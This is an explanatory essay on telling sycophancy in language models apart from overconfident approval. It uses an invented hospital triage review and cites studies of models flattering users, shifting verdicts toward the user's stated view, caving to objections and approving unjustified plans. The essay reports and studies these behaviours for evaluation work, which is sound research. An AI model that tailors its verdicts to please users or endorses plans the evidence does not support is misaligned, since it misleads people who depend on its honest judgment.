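# Telling overconfident approval by language models apart from agreement with the user

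## What is the difference between approving too easily and agreeing with the user?

Users ask language models for verdicts as well as information, such as whether a contract is safe to sign or a project should go ahead. A model that approves a bad plan may be going along with what the user wants, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may approve plans of that kind whoever asks, even a critic of the plan. This second failure has no settled name, but "overconfident approval" describes it well enough.

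Suppose a hospital wants to release triage software that reads arriving patients' symptoms and ranks how urgently each needs a doctor. The plan called for five safeguards. Three work: nurses can override a ranking, the system logs every decision, and an alarm sounds when a vital sign is missing. The other two are incomplete, because nobody has finished checking the system's accuracy on children or built the fallback for a network failure. A manager gives the file to a language model and asks whether to go ahead with the release.

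Overconfident approval means endorsing a proposal when the available evidence does not justify doing so, whoever wants it approved. For example, a yes to release is an overconfident approval if the evidence in the file does not justify release. Sycophancy is a shift in the model's answer towards what the user appears to want when the evidence has not changed. A stance is a preference or belief about the proposal that someone states in the prompt, such as a line from the manager about being keen to launch on Monday. A neutral request is a request for a verdict in which nobody states a preference.

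The stance effect is the approval rate when the user favours the proposal minus the rate when the user opposes it. Residual approval is the rate at which a model approves unjustified proposals when nobody in the prompt has stated a preference. Both must be measured across many files rather than from a single transcript. When a keen manager gets a yes, for example, a reader of that conversation can't tell what answer a worried manager would have got from the same file.

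### Two reviewers with the same score

Here is an invented case. Two models each review 100 files, all of which deserve rejection, under three conditions.

| Files approved out of 100 (invented figures) | User in favour | No view stated | User opposed | Stance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 78 | 75 | 5 points |
| Model B | 80 | 30 | 5 | 75 points |

Every file deserves rejection, so each of the first three figures is a false approval rate, the share of proposals deserving rejection that the model approves. Someone who tests only with an enthusiastic user gets 80 for both models and would probably call both sycophantic. That would be almost entirely wrong for Model A, which approves 78 files without any encouragement.

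The two models need different remedies. If the hospital removes every expression of preference from its files, Model B's false approvals fall from 80 to 30, while Model A's fall only from 80 to 78. Model A needs to handle the evidence differently, either by improving its discernment (how well its verdicts separate good proposals from bad) or by raising its approval threshold (how much evidence it needs before it says yes). Model B has the same problem to a lesser degree, because approving 30 out of 100 hopeless files is still a poor record for a safety reviewer.

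Real models have come close to both patterns. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Google's Flan-PaLM models would agree with 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, every model except the smallest disagreed almost every time. When the prompt introduced the user as a mathematics professor who accepted the sum, the models tended to switch to agreeing. This is an extreme form of Model B, with hardly any residual approval and a large response to the user.

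The researchers then trained the models on examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. The larger models learned to reject the false sums whatever the user said. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, ended up always agreeing with the false sums. Wei and colleagues suspect it was too small to tell true claims from false ones. Training meant to reduce sycophancy had produced a model similar to Model A, and anyone who measured only how much the user's opinion changed the answers would have considered the training a success.

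A small stance effect can also occur in a model that gives the user's opinion considerable weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a suggestion changes a model's answer only when its influence outweighs the original answer's lead. The rate of changed answers therefore depends on both how strongly the user influences the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer. Model A might give the user's opposition as much weight as Model B does and still say yes, because it favored yes much more strongly to begin with. Why Model A says yes makes no practical difference to the hospital, but it may matter to a developer trying to repair the model.

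### When an approval counts as a mistake

In the invented case, we assumed that all 100 files deserved rejection. In practice, someone has to establish that, usually in one of three ways.

One way to test whether a model approved something too easily is to wait for the outcome. If a hospital releases a triage system the model approved, and it sends sick children to the back of the queue, the approval looks bad. But a reckless release can turn out well by luck, and a system that never goes live leaves no outcome to check. Another way is to ask experts to judge the same file the model saw. This works before release, but experts disagree, so the quality of the test depends on the panel's judgment.

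The remaining way is to state how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *R* the harm from releasing an unsafe system and *D* the harm from holding back a safe one. Release has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*R* is less than *pD*, or equivalently when *p* > *R*/(*R* + *D*). If a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a wrong delay, the hospital should go ahead only when *p* exceeds 0.9.

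A model's verdict can be wrong even when its stated probability of success is right. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 and release requires 0.9. A model that reports 0.8 and recommends release has estimated the probability correctly but given the wrong verdict. If it instead reports 0.95 and recommends release, it has applied the right rule to an inflated estimate. Both recommendations count as overconfident approval, although only the inflated estimate is overconfidence in the everyday sense.

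A stance effect can be detected without knowing the right answer. If a model says yes to a keen manager and no to a worried one about the same file, the manager's attitude has changed the answer. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) define sycophancy in these causal terms: a model is sycophantic if it would have answered differently, given the same content, had the user taken a different view. They could therefore measure sycophancy on moral disputes and contested debate questions, which have no answer key. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) instead reserves "sycophantic agreement" for cases where the model echoes a factually wrong claim, so identifying it does require an answer key.

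The words "with the evidence unchanged" matter because a user's worry may itself be evidence. If the worried manager is also the hospital's head of paediatrics, it is sensible for a model to take the worry into account. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, handle this by choosing questions about the world on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model does not, and by screening out prompts that introduce new evidence.

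Botas and colleagues also object to yes-or-no scoring because people often defer only partly. An employee who is nearly certain a deal will collapse might tell a hopeful boss that it might not work out but there is still hope. The employee has deferred to the boss without endorsing the boss's view. To measure such shifts, Botas and colleagues had language models read each user prompt and each reply, and estimate what a speaker who meant it would pay for a bet worth a dollar if the claim were true. The Pander Score is the slope from regressing the reply estimates on the prompt estimates, both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

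In conversations covering 349 claims, the scores of flagship models in August 2026 ranged from roughly zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. The flagship scores then ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. A manager who asks for a launch announcement may therefore meet less resistance than one who asks whether to launch.

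The calculation fits a separate baseline for each claim, and the slope measures movement around that baseline. The score is therefore closely related to the stance effect but does not measure residual approval. For example, a model that endorsed the same false claims equally strongly for believers and sceptics would score zero.

### How sycophancy tests began

Early tests focused on agreement with the user, partly because of the questions they used. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which language models wrote the test items. Each item began with a short biography of the user, for example a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT, followed by a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The score was the share of answers that matched the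 user's likely view. Larger models matched it more often, and training on human feedback did not remove the tendency.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) still uses these items, drawing 300 from each of the three sets. Its political sample has 141 conservative and 159 liberal users. A model with fixed liberal opinions would match only 53% of those users, so a much higher rate has to come from adjusting to the person. Wei and colleagues also tested without the biography's opinion and found no lean towards the answers it would have favoured. But the questions have no correct answers, so no approval in these sets can count as unjustified, and the sets can be used to detect Model B's fault but not Model A's.

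Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, came closer to the hospital's situation by asking for feedback on a piece of work. They gave five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, solutions to mathematics problems, short arguments and poems. They first asked for comments without stating a preference, as a baseline. Then they repeated the request, adding that the user really liked the piece, had written it, really disliked it, or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the baseline ones. The final measure was how much more often this happened with the favourable versions than with the unfavourable ones.

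The assistants gave more positive feedback on work the user liked or had written, and more negative feedback on work the user disliked. In one example, Claude 2 assessed an argument about why the sun looks white from space. It described the same text as resting on a flawed premise when the user disliked it, but as a strong scientific argument with an accurate key premise when the user liked it.

The neutral request in this design is an advance, but it serves only as a point of comparison. An assistant that praised everything highly, with or without a hint from the user, would show no gap. Sharma and colleagues had generated their 300 arguments with instructions to hide a logical error in each one, so counting how often the baseline comments missed the error would have come close to measuring residual approval. The gap was enough to answer their own question, which was whether the user's preferences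 bias feedback.

### One word for many behaviours

Use of the word "sycophancy" has since spread. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but eleven models told them otherwise in 51% of cases on average. They call this social sycophancy, which makes sense because most people who post such a story hope to be told they were not in the wrong. But the measure compares the models' answers with the community's verdict and has no condition in which the user hopes to be found in the wrong. In the terms above, the 51% is a false approval rate that either Model A or Model B could produce, and an unknown share of it is sycophancy.

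Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, mapped the spread by reviewing 70 papers. Their taxonomy sorts behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The largest group, 44 papers, covers open agreement with a user's error on a matter that someone can check. Another 30 cover open endorsement of opinions and preferences. Some papers deal with praise for the user's abilities or validation of feelings, and one looks at how a model might quietly lower its standards for a particular user. (A paper can fall into several groups.)

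Benchmarks that measure different kinds of sycophancy can rank the same model very differently. SycEval, one benchmark in the review, tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The same experts differed widely on which of 24 behaviours counted as sycophancy, with agreement between individual raters at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

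The taxonomy is broad, but every cell describes a response to the user's error, opinion, abilities or feelings. A model that approves an unsafe triage system when nobody has expressed a view fits none of them. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) recommend plainer labels such as "agreeableness bias" where a study has not tested how people perceive the answers. This is sensible, but a plainer label does not show whether the agreeableness depends on who is asking.

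Researchers can use four controls to tell whether a model approves too easily or is agreeing with the user. The first is to present the same claim once neutrally, as a question, and once as an assertion, as Dubois, Ududec and colleagues did in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). The second is to attach opposite views to an identical file and compare the verdicts, as Bhalla and Gligorić do. The third is to present a proposal as the user's own and then as someone else's, much as Ben Natan and Tsur did in *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) when they asked models to settle a bet between two of the user's friends, and then the same bet between the user and a friend. The fourth is to have an automated process send the file to the model, with no user present, and count the approvals that remain.

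## Is a neutrally worded request a sound baseline?

In the simplest test for sycophancy, a researcher requests a verdict on the same file twice, once with no view in the prompt and once with the user arguing for approval. The researcher then subtracts the neutral approval rate from the rate when the user argues for approval. For the two invented reviewers, the difference is 2 points for Model A (80 minus 78) and 50 for Model B (80 minus 30).

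The neutral request provides both the baseline for measuring the user's influence and the figure for residual approval, so both depend on its wording. When nobody stated a preference, the average rate of "yes" across about a hundred models ranged from 31% to 71%, depending only on how the questions were phrased. A neutral request can therefore show that advocacy changes a model's answers, but a single wording can't establish by how much, or sometimes even in which direction.

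### What a low score for questions means

Dubois and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared questions with assertions of the same content. They had GPT-5 write 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, covering hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each question had ten matching assertions. Two plainly stated the claim and its opposite, and the other eight said that either "I" or "the user" believed, or was convinced of, the claim or its opposite.

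GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 3 on excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, alignment with the user's preferences and validation seeking, for a total between 0 and 15.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale, and the gap grew when the user sounded more certain. In the statistical model that Dubois and colleagues fitted, plain statements scored −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy. Most of that rise comes from expressing a belief at all. Views attributed to "I" drew somewhat more sycophancy than views attributed to "the user" (0.88 against 0.66).

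Rewriting assertions as questions reduced deference. With a control prompt, assertions scored 1.13. An instruction not to be sycophantic lowered this to 0.51, and an instruction to rephrase the input as a question before answering lowered it to 0.16. The score fell to −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model saw only the question. In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the score only from 1.42 to 1.19, while the plain instruction not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers build question rewriting into a model's standing instructions.

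The hospital could reword "I'm convinced the triage system is ready" as "Is the triage system ready?" right away. This would help a lot with Model B but very little with Model A.

The rubric might not reveal Model A's problem. All five rubric items describe deference, and a neutral question gives the model little to defer to. Suppose the manager asks whether to release the system, and the model replies in a level tone that three working safeguards are enough. The reply doesn't flatter the manager or repeat an opinion, so a grader could reasonably give 0 out of 15 to an approval that the evidence doesn't justify. The 40 questions also have no correct answers, so nobody could have counted false approvals among the replies.

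Even the zero point depends partly on the grader. Sonnet 4.5 scored the same answers higher than GPT-5 did, and the gap between the two graders (1.44 on the model's scale) was nearly as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 as answerers (1.56). The questions also covered only one direction of each claim, whereas the assertions ran both for and against it. For example, the models had to say whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, but never the reverse.

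### One decision in three neutral wordings

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about both options in each of 20 everyday decisions, one option at a time. Half the decisions were matters of taste, such as what to name a cat, and half were weightier, such as which job offer to take. The models could reply only yes or no, so the scoring needed no judge. Parikh asked each question neutrally in three wordings, then turned it into an assertion ending in "right?" or "maybe?".

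| Neutral question | Yes, neutral | Yes, with "right?" | Yes, with "maybe?" | Effect of "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with only Luna named | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7.1 points |
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with Luna and Willow named | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1.4 points |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17.0 points |

None of the neutral questions contains a preference, but the result depends on which one is used as the baseline. When the neutral question names both options, the panel seems almost unaffected by a user seeking agreement, with 14 models agreeing significantly less under "right?" and 12 significantly more. When the neutral question is "Should I go with Luna?", 81 models agree significantly less under "right?" and none significantly more.

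Asking about both options also gives a consistency check that needs no answer key. Let *b* be the share of decisions on which a model answers yes to both options, and *z* the share on which it answers yes to neither. The overall rate of yes is (1 + *b* − *z*)/2, which is 50% for a model that always approves exactly one option. When the prompt showed both names, Claude Sonnet 5 answered yes 79% of the time, so it must have approved both options in at least 58% of pairs. Luna and Willow can't each be better than the other, so those double approvals include errors whichever name the owner prefers.

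"Should I go with Luna?" is different, because it is only a question about whether Luna is good enough. An adviser can say yes to Luna and, in another conversation, yes to Willow. By the same arithmetic, an average of 71% means models approved both options at least 42% of the time. That isn't a mistake when both are defensible, but it would be at the hospital, which can't release the system on Monday and also hold it back until the network fallback works. Unfortunately, a manager would naturally ask, "Should we go ahead?"

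The low figure of 31% isn't evidence of good judgement either. When both names were shown, models more often answered "no" to each, which Parikh interprets as declining to rank two matters of taste. A forced yes-or-no answer hides the reason for a "no". A human coder classified 24 of 47 longer replies that opened with "no" as refusals or versions of "it depends".

Subtracting the neutral rate would correct for all this if agreement under "right?" changed by the same amount as the neutral rate, but it changes by less. Within a model, a wording that raised the neutral rate by 10 points raised agreement under "right?" by about 6. If *n* is the neutral rate and *c* a constant, agreement under "right?" is roughly *c* + 0.6*n*, and the measured effect is that minus *n*, or *c* − 0.4*n*. A higher neutral rate therefore lowers the measured effect even when the relationship between the two rates stays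 the same.

Some of this could have been noise, since *n* appears on both sides of the calculation. Parikh checked by estimating the neutral rate from half of the replies and the effect from the other half, and got nearly the same slope (−0.37). The slope also explains most of the difference between the wordings. It predicts that changing the question from "Is Luna the better choice?", with only Luna named, to "Should I go with Luna?" would lower the effect by 8.6 points, and the actual drop was 9.9.

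In individual models, the neutral wording can greatly change the measured effect of adding "right?". When the question named both options, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes to 2% of neutral questions and to none with "right?", so it looks unaffected by the tag. When the question named only one option ("Should I go with Luna?"), adding "right?" lowered its yes rate by 51 points, from 59% to 8%. At the other end of the range, GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to 91% of neutral questions that named one option, which left little room for an increase, and "right?" added only 4 points. When the question named both options, its neutral rate was 56%, and "right?" added 29 points.

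Changing the baseline can also alter conclusions about trends across model releases. Parikh's first version of the study covered 45 models and used only the wording that names one option. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Parikh took its results to mean that models were becoming more resistant to bids for agreement. The larger study found the same trend under that wording, with a correlation of −0.50 between release order and the "right?" effect within model families. The correlation weakened to −0.32 when the question named both options, and to −0.13 after Parikh left out models that had almost never said yes in the first place. For "Should I go with Luna?" it was −0.11, indistinguishable from no trend.

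Comparisons between models under one wording are more reliable. Within a wording, a model's neutral rate was almost unrelated to its "right?" effect, and the models' effects under the two "better choice" wordings correlated at 0.79. A single neutral question may therefore rank models fairly well, even though the zero point it sets is arbitrary.

### Advocacy also comes in several wordings

Agreement with a leading question is no more stable than the baseline subtracted from it. When Parikh replaced the tag "right?" with a plain statement, "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose over the neutral question by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. The model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less than its baseline with "right?" and 48 points more when the user had settled on the option.

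Both phrasings reveal the same preference, so a model that discounted leading questions should treat them alike. The difference seems to come from the grammatical form rather than the preference. Across models, the effects of "right?" and "correct?" correlated at 0.89, while those of "right?" and the stated choice correlated at only 0.29. Of the 17 tag-resistant models that Parikh tested with "I'm leaning toward Luna", 15 also agreed at least as often as they did when asked the neutral question, which is evidence against the explanation that a settled decision seems too late to contradict.

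These results complicate the finding by Dubois and colleagues that deference grows with the user's certainty. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of 106 models when the question named one option, by 27.3 points on average. Part of the gap exists because "maybe" weakens the claim, so a model can accept that Luna might be better and also that Willow might be. That explanation applies less to "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where the gap was still 20.6 points. Sounding surer can evidently raise or lower agreement, depending on the words used to express certainty.

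Parikh also followed these responses through four open training pipelines, comparing the base model with later checkpoints. None of the checkpoints resisted "right?". Agreement with a stated choice grew in all four pipelines during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 points in the base model to 42 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All four finished models showed the extra agreement with "maybe?", which none of the base models had.

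Recent commercial models may therefore resist because of a training step that the open recipes lack, though checkpoints can't show what it is. If developers trained against phrases like "right?", a benchmark built on that phrase would show the problem as fixed even though the same models still agreed with anyone who stated a choice plainly.

### Reporting the level and the change separately

One remedy is to report the baseline separately from the difference. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine open models on social questions, wording each one in eight ways. One version was neutral. In six others, the user sounded certain, sounded hesitant, asked for reassurance, was upset, mentioned people who agreed, or mentioned people who disagreed. The last version asked for an independent judgement. They scored each reply 1 if it affirmed the user and 0 if it did not.

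Their baseline score is the share of replies labeled 1 under the neutral form. Their sensitivity score is the share of pairs of an item's eight labels in which the two labels differ. If *m* of the eight replies affirm the user, that share is *m*(8 − *m*)/28. It is 0 when all eight labels match, 0.25 when one differs from the rest, and about 0.57, its maximum, when they split evenly.

Llama 3.1 8B affirmed the user on 67% of neutrally worded, open-ended advice questions, and its sensitivity was only 0.124. Like Model A, it gives much of its approval without encouragement. Llama 3.2 3B agreed with 50% of a set of unsupported statements when they were worded neutrally, and its sensitivity was 0.234, about what would result if one label in every eight differed from the rest. Huang and colleagues caution against comparing raw scores across datasets, but within each dataset the baseline agreement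 rate and sensitivity measure different things, and a high baseline often came with low sensitivity.

The sensitivity score has no direction, so a model that always affirms the user gets the same 0 as one that never does. It also counts a fall in affirmation after a request for independent judgement as instability, although most people would call that an improvement. Huang and colleagues therefore also report signed changes. Asking for reassurance raised agreement with the unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, and two paraphrases of the request raised it by about 20. When the user was upset, agreement with the same statements barely changed, and the direction of the change reversed when the researchers rephrased the cue.

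The neutral prompt adds no further pressure, but many of the statements already convey the user's view because they are people's own accounts of their lives. One is from someone who feels taken for granted by a man who ignores them for days. The baseline score therefore mixes residual approval with deference to the user's view. The hospital would have the same problem if the launch team had written the file and described the missing fallback as a minor outstanding item, even if the request itself only asked "Should we release the system?"

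Work on factual questions points to the same separation. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured how strongly each of 56 open models favoured the truth under a neutral prompt and how far pressure shifted that preference. Where instruction tuning made models harder to sway, it did so mainly by strengthening their initial preference for the truth.

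### Other differences between the two requests

A baseline can also fail because the neutral and advocating prompts differ in something besides the user's view. SycEval, the benchmark of factual rebuttals, compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. Its developers found that models caved more often to early objections and attributed this to timing. But Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that, at the two mildest of the benchmark's four strengths of objection, the late objection only told the model it was wrong, while the early one also named an alternative answer.

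Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and tested it on three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the timing result reversed in three of five combinations of model and task, with early objections producing less caving than late ones. The mismatch affects only half of SycEval's objection strengths, so it can't explain the whole published gap. They also did not test the commercial models that SycEval had scored. But reanalyzing the original scores could not have separated the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer.

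The same slip is easy to make with a neutral request. "What should we do about the triage system?" and "I think we should release the triage system" differ both in whether the user has a view and in whether anyone has mentioned release. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of a mention alone. They told models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only that B was one of the listed options, and this shifted the log-odds towards B by 50% to 100% as much as a professor's endorsement did.

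Social detail had comparatively little effect when the user named no answer. In De Marez and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of answers flipped when a user claimed to be a professor but endorsed no answer, while endorsements of a wrong answer flipped 17% to 55%. The neutral request should therefore name the same option as the advocating one. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test built around African-language content, keeps the named answer fixed and varies how assertively the user presents it.

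Gupta and colleagues found that the position of the formatting instruction, such as a line telling the model to reply with a single letter, is also a confound. Moving it from the user's objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. Because the two instructions differed slightly in wording, the researchers repeated the test with free-form answers and an identical sentence. Moving that sentence lowered caving by 5.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B and made no detectable difference in Qwen3-4B. Larger models may be less sensitive to the position.

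Researchers also use neutral prompts to choose their questions, which can remove the failures the hospital cares about. De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which a model already favoured the truth, which suited their aim of studying how pressure corrupts existing knowledge. Applied to the hospital's files, the same filter would discard the 78 that Model A approves without encouragement and leave 22 on which it looks careful.

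### Writing a better neutral condition

So one neutral request is not enough for the hospital. "Is the triage system ready for release?", "Should we release it?" and "Should we release it now or wait until all five safeguards work?" are all neutral, and nobody can know beforehand which gives the right baseline. The testers should run all three and publish the approval rate for each. If a model approves 20 hopeless files under one wording and 60 under another, they should report that difference as a result, because an average of 40 would hide it.

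They should also ask, in a separate conversation, "Should we hold the system back?" If the file deserves rejection, the model should answer no to release and yes to holding back. Two yeses suggest that the model approves whatever the question proposes, or that it has an answer-word preference, a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of what the word means in that question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) both use reworded and reversed questions to look for such habits. Two noes may be caution or a refusal to answer, so the model needs the option to answer that it can't tell.

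Everything else should match across prompts, including the file, the option named and the place of the formatting instruction. Each prompt also needs several runs. Gupta and colleagues took 20 replies per prompt because a model that gives way in a fifth of its replies will appear never to do so if the tester looks only at its most likely answer.

The results should give approval rates as well as the differences between them, because a reviewer that went from 3 approvals to 5 would show the same 2-point difference as Model A. A researcher who only wants to know how much the user's view matters can leave out the neutral request and compare opposite views, as Bhalla and Gligorić do, but would then have no measure of residual approval.

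## What does reversing the user's stance show, and what does it miss?

To reverse the user's stance, a tester sends a model the same file and question twice. In one version the user, a manager, adds, "I'm certain the triage system is ready for release." In the other, the manager is certain that it isn't. If the model reliably approves the release in the first version and rejects it in the second, the manager's remark caused the difference.

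This test doesn't need an answer key or a neutral wording. It detects Model B but mostly misses Model A, because a model that approves both copies shows no stance effect.

### Measuring the shift

Bhalla and Gligorić turned the comparison into a score called SWAY, short for Shift-Weighted Agreement Yield. The tester picks one answer as the reference, for example "yes", and calculates

*S* = log₁₀ [ (*P*(yes | user suggests yes) + τ) / (*P*(yes | user suggests no) + τ) ]

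Each *P* is the share of prompts on which the model answers yes, and τ is a constant (0.000001) that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the user's suggestion made no difference. A score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often when the user suggested it, and a negative score means it answered yes less often when the user suggested it.

Bhalla and Gligorić drew 500 prompts from each of three sets. In the first, the model judged whether someone describing a quarrel online was in the wrong. In the second, it chose the better of two machine-written answers. In the third, it answered debate questions, such as whether video games make kids smarter. The user's suggestion was worded in twelve ways, from "It might be the case" to "Consider that it is certainly the case", and each wording had a negative version.

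Most of the six models followed the user. On the quarrels, average scores ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which means Mistral blamed the poster about three times as often when the user did. The shifts were larger when the models chose between two answers, ranging from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral. On the debate questions, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.66, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06. Haiku scored −0.97 when the user asked "Isn't it certainly the case?" or the negative version of that question, which means it said yes about nine times as often when the user suggested no.

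Scores tended to rise with the user's certainty, and many of the highest scores came after commands beginning "Consider that". Such a command could reasonably count as an instruction to adopt the premise, so those scores may partly reflect instruction-following.

The largest score, 5.97 for Mistral, depends heavily on τ. The score implies that Mistral chose answer A on about 93% of prompts when the user was certain of A, and on none when the user was certain it wasn't A. If Mistral had chosen A on just one of the 500 prompts in the second group, the score would have been about 2.7.

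Bhalla and Gligorić also tried two remedies on the debate questions. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some but made Llama 4 Scout worse. The other remedy was a reasoning exercise, introduced with ten worked examples. The model identifies what the user suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and works out which side general knowledge favours. It then gives the answer it would reach if it ignored the user, followed by a final answer.

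With this exercise, scores at the highest level of certainty fell to 0.01 for Mistral, 0.02 for Opus and 0.06 for Llama, though Gemma still scored 0.37. Haiku overcorrected, with its average dropping from −0.06 to about −0.23. At the highest certainty, it answered yes 2.4 times as often when the user suggested no as when the user suggested yes. The worked examples may have contributed, because the model's first answer contradicts the user in all ten, though its final answer sides with the user in five. A hospital reviewer that behaved like Haiku would be more likely to approve the release when the manager objected to it.

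### What the score leaves out

Suppose four models each review a large set of files that all deserve rejection. Models A and B are from the earlier example.

| Invented reviewer | Approves, user in favour | Approves, user opposed | SWAY on approvals | SWAY on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 80% | 5% | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Model C | 95% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.30 |
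| Model D | 19% | 18% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Model C's score on approvals is log₁₀(0.95/0.90), or about 0.02, which looks close to perfect. If the tester counts rejections instead, Model C rejects 10% of files when the user wants a rejection and 5% when the user wants approval, so its score is log₁₀(0.10/0.05), or about 0.30. Both calculations use the same replies. The sum of the two scores (0.32 for Model C) is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so it doesn't depend on which verdict the tester counts.

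The sum still doesn't measure how many bad files Model C approves. Model D gets the same score on approvals as Model C, with a fifth as many false approvals. Evaluations should therefore report the approval rate with an opposed user separately. When Model C approves 90% of bad files over the manager's objections, a wish to please the manager can't be the reason. That rate is also a conservative estimate of residual approval, as long as the objections don't make the model more likely to approve, as they sometimes did with Haiku.

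Under a strong assumption, a tester could estimate residual approval from the two rates alone. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) treats each answer as either honest, reporting the model's own view, or sycophantic, reporting the user's view. Let λ be the share of sycophantic answers and *h* the approval rate among honest ones. If λ is the same for every file, the approval rate is λ + (1 − λ)*h* when the user is in favour and (1 − λ)*h* when the user is opposed. The stance effect, which is the difference between these two rates, is then λ.

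For Model C, this gives a λ of 0.05 and an honest approval rate of about 95%. For Model B, it gives a λ of 0.75 and an honest approval rate of 20%, well below the 30% that Model B approved when nobody stated a view. The assumption of a constant λ is probably wrong for real models too, because a model should be more likely to adopt the user's view on files where it was nearly undecided.

### How far the model leaned beforehand

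De Marez and colleagues measured that initial lean separately from the effect of pressure. They gave models factual questions with one true and one false option, and defined the model's margin for the truth as

*S* = log *P*(true answer) − log *P*(false answer)

Let *S*₀ be the margin under a neutral prompt and *Sₜ* the margin after someone endorses the false answer. The push is *S*₀ − *Sₜ*, and a model that began with the true answer switches to the false one when the push exceeds *S*₀. For example, a push of 2 flips a model whose neutral margin is 1 but not one whose neutral margin is 3.

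De Marez and colleagues tested 56 checkpoints of open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, with 13 manipulations. Five included no endorsement of an answer and served as controls. In the other eight, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers and a random person's flipped 46%, while a majority opinion flipped only 21%. When the endorsement was the user's own belief, the rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one.

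Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on identical items. The median margin in favor of the true answer rose by 10.75 log units. The tuned models' margins were also more spread out, and after adjusting for that, De Marez and colleagues found no clear difference in how far pressure moved tuned and untuned models. The benefit was unreliable below about 7 billion parameters, where tuning sometimes made models much easier to flip.

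In the hospital example, a model may lean towards approving when it shouldn't, and it will then likewise approve even if the manager is worried.

The number of flips also depends on how many items are near the decision boundary. When someone offered the models a reward for the false answer, the typical item was much further from flipping after instruction tuning, yet the flip rate barely changed. Tuning prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones. A hospital that tests only hopeless files may therefore see almost no stance effect, then be surprised by a large one on borderline files. Where the model's probabilities are available, testers should record them along with the verdicts.

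### Agreeing with both sides

A user can also assert each side of a question in separate conversations and ask the model whether it agrees. Buchan (2026) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, using 25 topics that ranged from matters of taste to settled facts. On seven of them, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with whichever side the user took, 93% of the time on average.

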